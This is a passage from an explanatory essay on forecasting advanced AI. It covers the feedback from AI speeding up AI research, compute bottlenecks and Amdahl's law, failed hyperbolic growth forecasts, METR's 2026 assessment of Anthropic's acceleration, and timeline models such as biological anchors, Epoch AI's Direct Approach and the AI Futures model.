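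Cunningham and colleagues estimate that s, the productivity gain from each extra point, has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect s to rise as models improve.

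I would put more weight on how sensitive the answer is than on the answer.

If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold drops to 8% per point, which 9% already exceeds. If r is 0.68, the threshold is 23%.

### Amdahl's law and scarce compute

Even a high r may not matter if AI can speed up only part of the work. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. The rest takes as long as before. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

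1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, this can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on planning, coding and analysis and 20 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI did the planning, coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 20 days, making it five times faster. To speed it up further, researchers would need more computers or would have to learn more from each experiment.

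Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but in practice people do more of whatever gets easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa points out that if everything other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise output only up to a fixed limit. If coding originally took half the time, output could at most double. So either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code is worth less, because engineers who can test ideas more easily will test weaker ones.

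Experiments need a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. One common way to model this, used by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labor gives 3.5 times the progress, and 100 times the labor gives 12.6 times. Progress has no ceiling, unlike in Amdahl's law, but the gains from adding labor shrink quickly. Fixing compute also lowers r. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 applies when labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows, r is 0.55, and progress fades even after full automation. For r to exceed 1 with compute fixed, the combined r for labor and compute has to be more than 1.8.

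Researchers don't yet know whether compute is this scarce. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. Another study of how well labor can replace compute was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, such as training runs that take three months or more and a shortage of data in fields like biology, where tests are slow.

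Some of the work that AI does best can also yield only limited gains. If code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code can run only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the gains in one part of the process and progress is then limited by the other parts.

### Older claims of acceleration

People predicted this kind of acceleration long before AI could do research. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps build the next. His main evidence was that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001. He expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's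 computing speed.

In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000 and did about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 600 times less than Kurzweil had forecast. Consumer graphics cards did more operations per dollar, but still fell far short of his forecast. The doubling time didn't keep shrinking either. Estimates for AI chips now range from 1.7 to 2.6 years, longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

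Population gave an even more striking curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, fitted this hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over nearly 2,000 years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. N reaches infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact date was partly a joke, and the paper said this would happen only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia. The curve and an AI explosion rest on similar ideas. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and the growth rate rises.

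| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The forecast did very well for three decades. Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that population was still ahead of schedule, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the same of 1994. But the mechanism behind the forecast had already failed by then. The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, when the formula required 3%. Because the total changes slowly, a plot of the growth rate would have shown the break decades before the actual and predicted totals diverged.

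Falling birth rates explain the model's failure better than its omission of finite resources, which is the explanation *End of the world in 2026?* suggests. In its 1960 report on the forecast, Time noted that food production in advanced countries had kept well ahead of population. Families in those countries were already small. As people got richer and more girls went to school, couples chose to have fewer children. Better technology no longer led to more people, so the loop broke without any famine. The forecast date passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive.

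A single hyperbola may not fit the whole period either. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, then hyperbolic growth from about 1700. That hyperbola would reach infinity in 2030.

David Roodman applied the same idea to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Most of his data points are rough guesses about the distant past, and growth in recent decades has been slower than such a curve implies. As with population, the feedback stopped because extra output no longer leads to extra people. AI could restore it, because a company can spend extra money on chips to run more AI researchers. The historical curves are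 therefore a reason to take this feedback seriously, though they provide little evidence about the date.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

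METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
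| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz also notes that including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

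The choice of baseline may explain some of the acceleration too. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. METR's baseline starts six months before the first reasoning model came out, so it includes both slower and faster progress. METR lists an unusually slow baseline as a reason the true acceleration could be smaller.

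METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

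Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that part of the progress comes from training compute, which hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Because ideas also get used up faster, she estimates that it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

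By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the researchers' work. Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, show AI completing 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. For both the tenfold gain and the 26% figure to be right, AI must also greatly speed up most of the work that people still direct closely. That is a demanding condition, so the true gain in labor may be smaller, and something else may account for more of the acceleration.

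Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks much of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments, which METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute to match. Under Greenblatt's exponents, if labor and compute increase equally, labor supplies 55% of the extra progress. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI labor a 44% share. However, Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and if Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, some of compute's share is an indirect effect of AI.

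The acceleration doesn't show whether r is above 1. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up with compute and staff held constant, but Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. The pace of progress could double while the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising after growth in compute had slowed.

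*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasters, but it is also one of the hardest to check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed details of bottlenecks and forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and key intermediate measures. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

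Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

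More data may come. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Estimating r would also require the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, which is among the things Anthropic redacted.

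## How are these laws combined into forecasts of advanced AI?

Forecasters usually combine several of these laws to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They multiply spending on the largest training run by price-performance to get training compute, then multiply that by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. The forecast date is the year when effective compute passes the amount needed to train an AI of the chosen ability with the algorithms of some base year.

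If effective compute grows G-fold a year and the threshold is X times today's level, the wait in years is

ln X / ln G

Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so G is 15 and a thousandfold gain takes 2.6 years. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.49-fold a year. G would then be about 4.5, and the same gain would take 4.6 years. The table gives the years needed for a thousandfold gain at other rates.

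| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold | Compute grows 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 7.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.3-fold | 3.7 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 2.1-fold | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most when compute grows slowly. Raising it from 2.1-fold to tenfold a year, roughly the range of current estimates, brings the forecast date forward by about a year if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and by three and a half years if spending is flat. Price-performance matters least. Lowering its growth from 1.49-fold to 1.3-fold a year delays the forecast date by less than two months if spending keeps growing, and by nearly six months if it doesn't.

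The threshold is harder to estimate than any of these rates. Each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the forecast date by ten months if growth is 15-fold a year, or by a year and a half if it is 4.5-fold.

### Why the inputs move together

The table varies compute and algorithms independently, but a slump in spending would probably slow both. If compute grew 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, the part of the algorithmic gain that depends on larger training runs would shrink from 1.75-fold a year to 1.15-fold. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve about twofold a year instead of threefold, and the thousandfold gain would take 6.4 years instead of 4.6.

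Other links work in the same direction. Researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Lower chip sales would slow the fall in chip prices if Wright's law is even partly right. Investors pay for larger training runs because the last ones produced better models, so disappointing progress would reduce spending. A forecast that draws each input independently will therefore give too narrow a range of dates, because the inputs would tend to fall short of or exceed expectations together. The range should be wide even without these links, since several of the rates come from only a few years of data.

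### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, applied this method to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She took her threshold from biology. Under one anchor, training would take as much computation as all animal brains have done over the course of evolution. Others started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI had to learn to plan for, from seconds to years. She weighted six anchors by how plausible she found them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

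Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits Cotra's forecast in 2026, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper, though she didn't allow for longer training runs. She greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
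|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is implied by the other two figures in its column.) The gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth a year compounds to a factor of almost 700 in six years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of this gap. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, the compute forecast was worse than it looks here, and algorithms account for about 60% of the gap.

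Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition, which found a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built yet. That adjustment caused only about a third of the error, and most of the error came from assuming that the compute needed to match an old image classifier would fall as fast as the compute needed to match a frontier language model. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

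Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, did worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their tournament predictions of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model and left her threshold unchanged. This moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

The threshold drew the most criticism. Cotra's distribution for it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* doubts that such a calculation should make anyone much less uncertain about the date. At the growth rate she assumed, crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Defenders of the report replied that it doesn't assume developers will build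 transformative AI in any particular way.

So far no such break has come, and the growth of compute has driven much of the progress, as Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten also finds that dropping every anchor except the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days would barely have changed her result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to the choice of anchors than it looks, but the threshold could still be wrong. The blogger Nostalgebraist made the criticism that has held up best. He argued that an apparently complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned the thin evidence for the algorithmic rate almost in passing.

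Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Cotra's report, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that increase takes 3.4 years even without AI speeding up the research. His model originally put full automation at around 2040. Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's growth rates gives 2030.

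### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to replace the biological threshold with one based on scaling laws. Its Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that an expert judge can't tell from human ones.

The link is the model's reducible loss, R. An ideal judge who reads the model's text gains evidence that a machine wrote it, and the logarithm of the odds rises by R per token on average. To reach odds of ten to one, the ideal judge needs ln 10 / R tokens. A human judge is slower by some factor s, so the number of tokens needed is

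K = s × ln 10 / R

By the corrected scaling formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss (R) was 0.156, so an ideal judge could identify its text after about 15 tokens. Epoch AI's central guess is that a person needs 53 times as many (s = 53), or about 780. It puts the number a person would need for AI to be transformative (K) between 2,000 and 222,000, with a midpoint near 21,000. Reaching the midpoint means cutting R by a factor of 27. Since R falls only as compute to the power 0.18, that takes about 90 million times Chinchilla's compute, or 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

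If training compute is still growing fivefold a year, the largest run now takes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Three years of threefold annual algorithmic gains since 2023 raise that to about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. This threshold is about 500 times higher. Effective compute would reach it in 2.3 years at 15-fold annual growth, or in just over four years if spending stopped growing. Epoch AI's full simulation used slower algorithmic progress and capped training budgets at a share of world output. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084.

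The agreement on 2029 means little, because the threshold depends so heavily on guesses. The largest training runs have already passed it if K is 2,000 tokens, but would not reach it until about 2034 if K is 222,000. Both K and s came from polls of Epoch AI's own staff, and Epoch AI calls s perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The threshold also depends on the scaling law. Epoch AI used the original Chinchilla formula, which gives a threshold several hundred times higher than the corrected formula does for the same judge.

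The main objection is that AI doesn't have to pass for a human scientist to transform science. A model can learn from checked answers instead of imitating people, and a correct proof is useful even if its style shows that an AI wrote it. Epoch AI accepts this and treats its result as a soft upper bound. Its simulation therefore moves every threshold closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by two-sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. That turns 10³⁴ into about 10³¹. The direction makes sense, but the fraction is a judgment, and it shifts the date by more than two years at 15-fold annual growth. An objection in the opposite direction is that the formula describes predicting internet text, and nobody knows how well that carries over to research.

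### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takes its threshold from what AI can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages:

1. METR's time horizons, extended into the future, set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. Faster coding speeds up research until AI also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The project calls this a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR.
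3. AI then does all the research on AI. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and otherwise slows until more compute arrives.

The model simulates these stages many times with different inputs, some measured and others guessed. Its median date for a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 for the project's previous model. The date moved later mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

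One of the guesses is the time horizon an automated coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The table shows how each change affects a simple exponential projection. The projection starts in February 2026 from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

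| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | Spring 2031 |
| 4 months | Three years | Late 2029 |
| 4 months | One year | Spring 2029 |

Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, earlier than any of these, partly because the doubling time can shrink in the model. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year in spring 2028, three years two months later, and infinity by mid-2029. On this curve, the date depends heavily on the assumed 10% and very little on the choice of threshold.

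The project argues that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length. That doesn't show that the curve is already bending upward, and METR's data so far fit an ordinary exponential. In 2025 the physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the project's earlier model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. As quoted in the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual justification or a test against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and found neither in this one. The project answered that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that it uses other evidence itself. That is a fair defense of publishing the model, but it doesn't justify the shape of the curve.

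The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that they are two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies, a much smaller gap than the one in Naam's critique. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 20 equals about 16 months of progress. By August 2026 the project was giving more weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, partly because people can more easily agree on what value would mean full automation.

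### The November 2026 update

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, still gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. All of them now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028.

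They reached the SAR date by several routes:

| Method | Forecast date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

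These methods agree, but they are less independent than the table suggests, because most rely on METR's heavily redacted assessment or on what Anthropic says about itself. The forecast in the last row also depends a lot on the recent path. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues additionally required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

The update also showed that the model had forecast poorly, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this but couldn't settle on what had gone wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure is reasonable if the model's structure is right and its inputs happened to be off. If the structure is wrong, those simulations may match for the wrong reasons, and their later course is weak evidence of what will happen.

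*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the strongest case against the update. Part of the case is that, in one model, doubling the growth rate of compute for experiments by itself speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold.

He also finds the required gain in researchers' productivity implausible. To explain a speed-up of about 1.6-fold, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times faster. That is equivalent to having roughly 50 times as many researchers, because extra people duplicate work and wait for each other. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its research staff to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that the current models make each researcher only about 1.3 times faster, which by Tadepalli's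 calculation speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%. The survey covers a different company, and people may be bad at judging such hypothetical trades, but it is at least as good as the informal polls behind the high figures.

Lifland and colleagues concede that self-reported gains may be too high, but their extrapolation of research taste relies only on the recent pace of progress, whatever caused it, and still predicts an SAR by the end of 2027. The cause does affect how long that pace can last, however. If it came from a rapid increase in experiment compute, progress will slow once the company can't keep expanding that compute so quickly.

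Tadepalli also objects that, after an SAR, the model treats AI that beats experts in every field as a further milestone of AI research, although reaching it may require data from fields where experiments are slow. METR studied only AI research, so its findings are no evidence on this point. Even if an SAR arrived in 2027, AI that can do every expert's job could take much longer.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates greatly. Suppose that in November 2026 an SAR was three years away at the pace of progress before AI began to help.

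| Speed-up due to AI | Time to an SAR | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | November 2029 |
| Stays at 1.3-fold | 2.3 years | Early 2029 |
| Stays at 1.7-fold | 1.8 years | August 2028 |
| Starts at 1.7-fold and keeps rising as fast as from 1.2-fold in May | 1.2 years | January 2028 |

The three years are only an assumption, but every value in the first column except "none" is within or close to the range consistent with METR's evidence.
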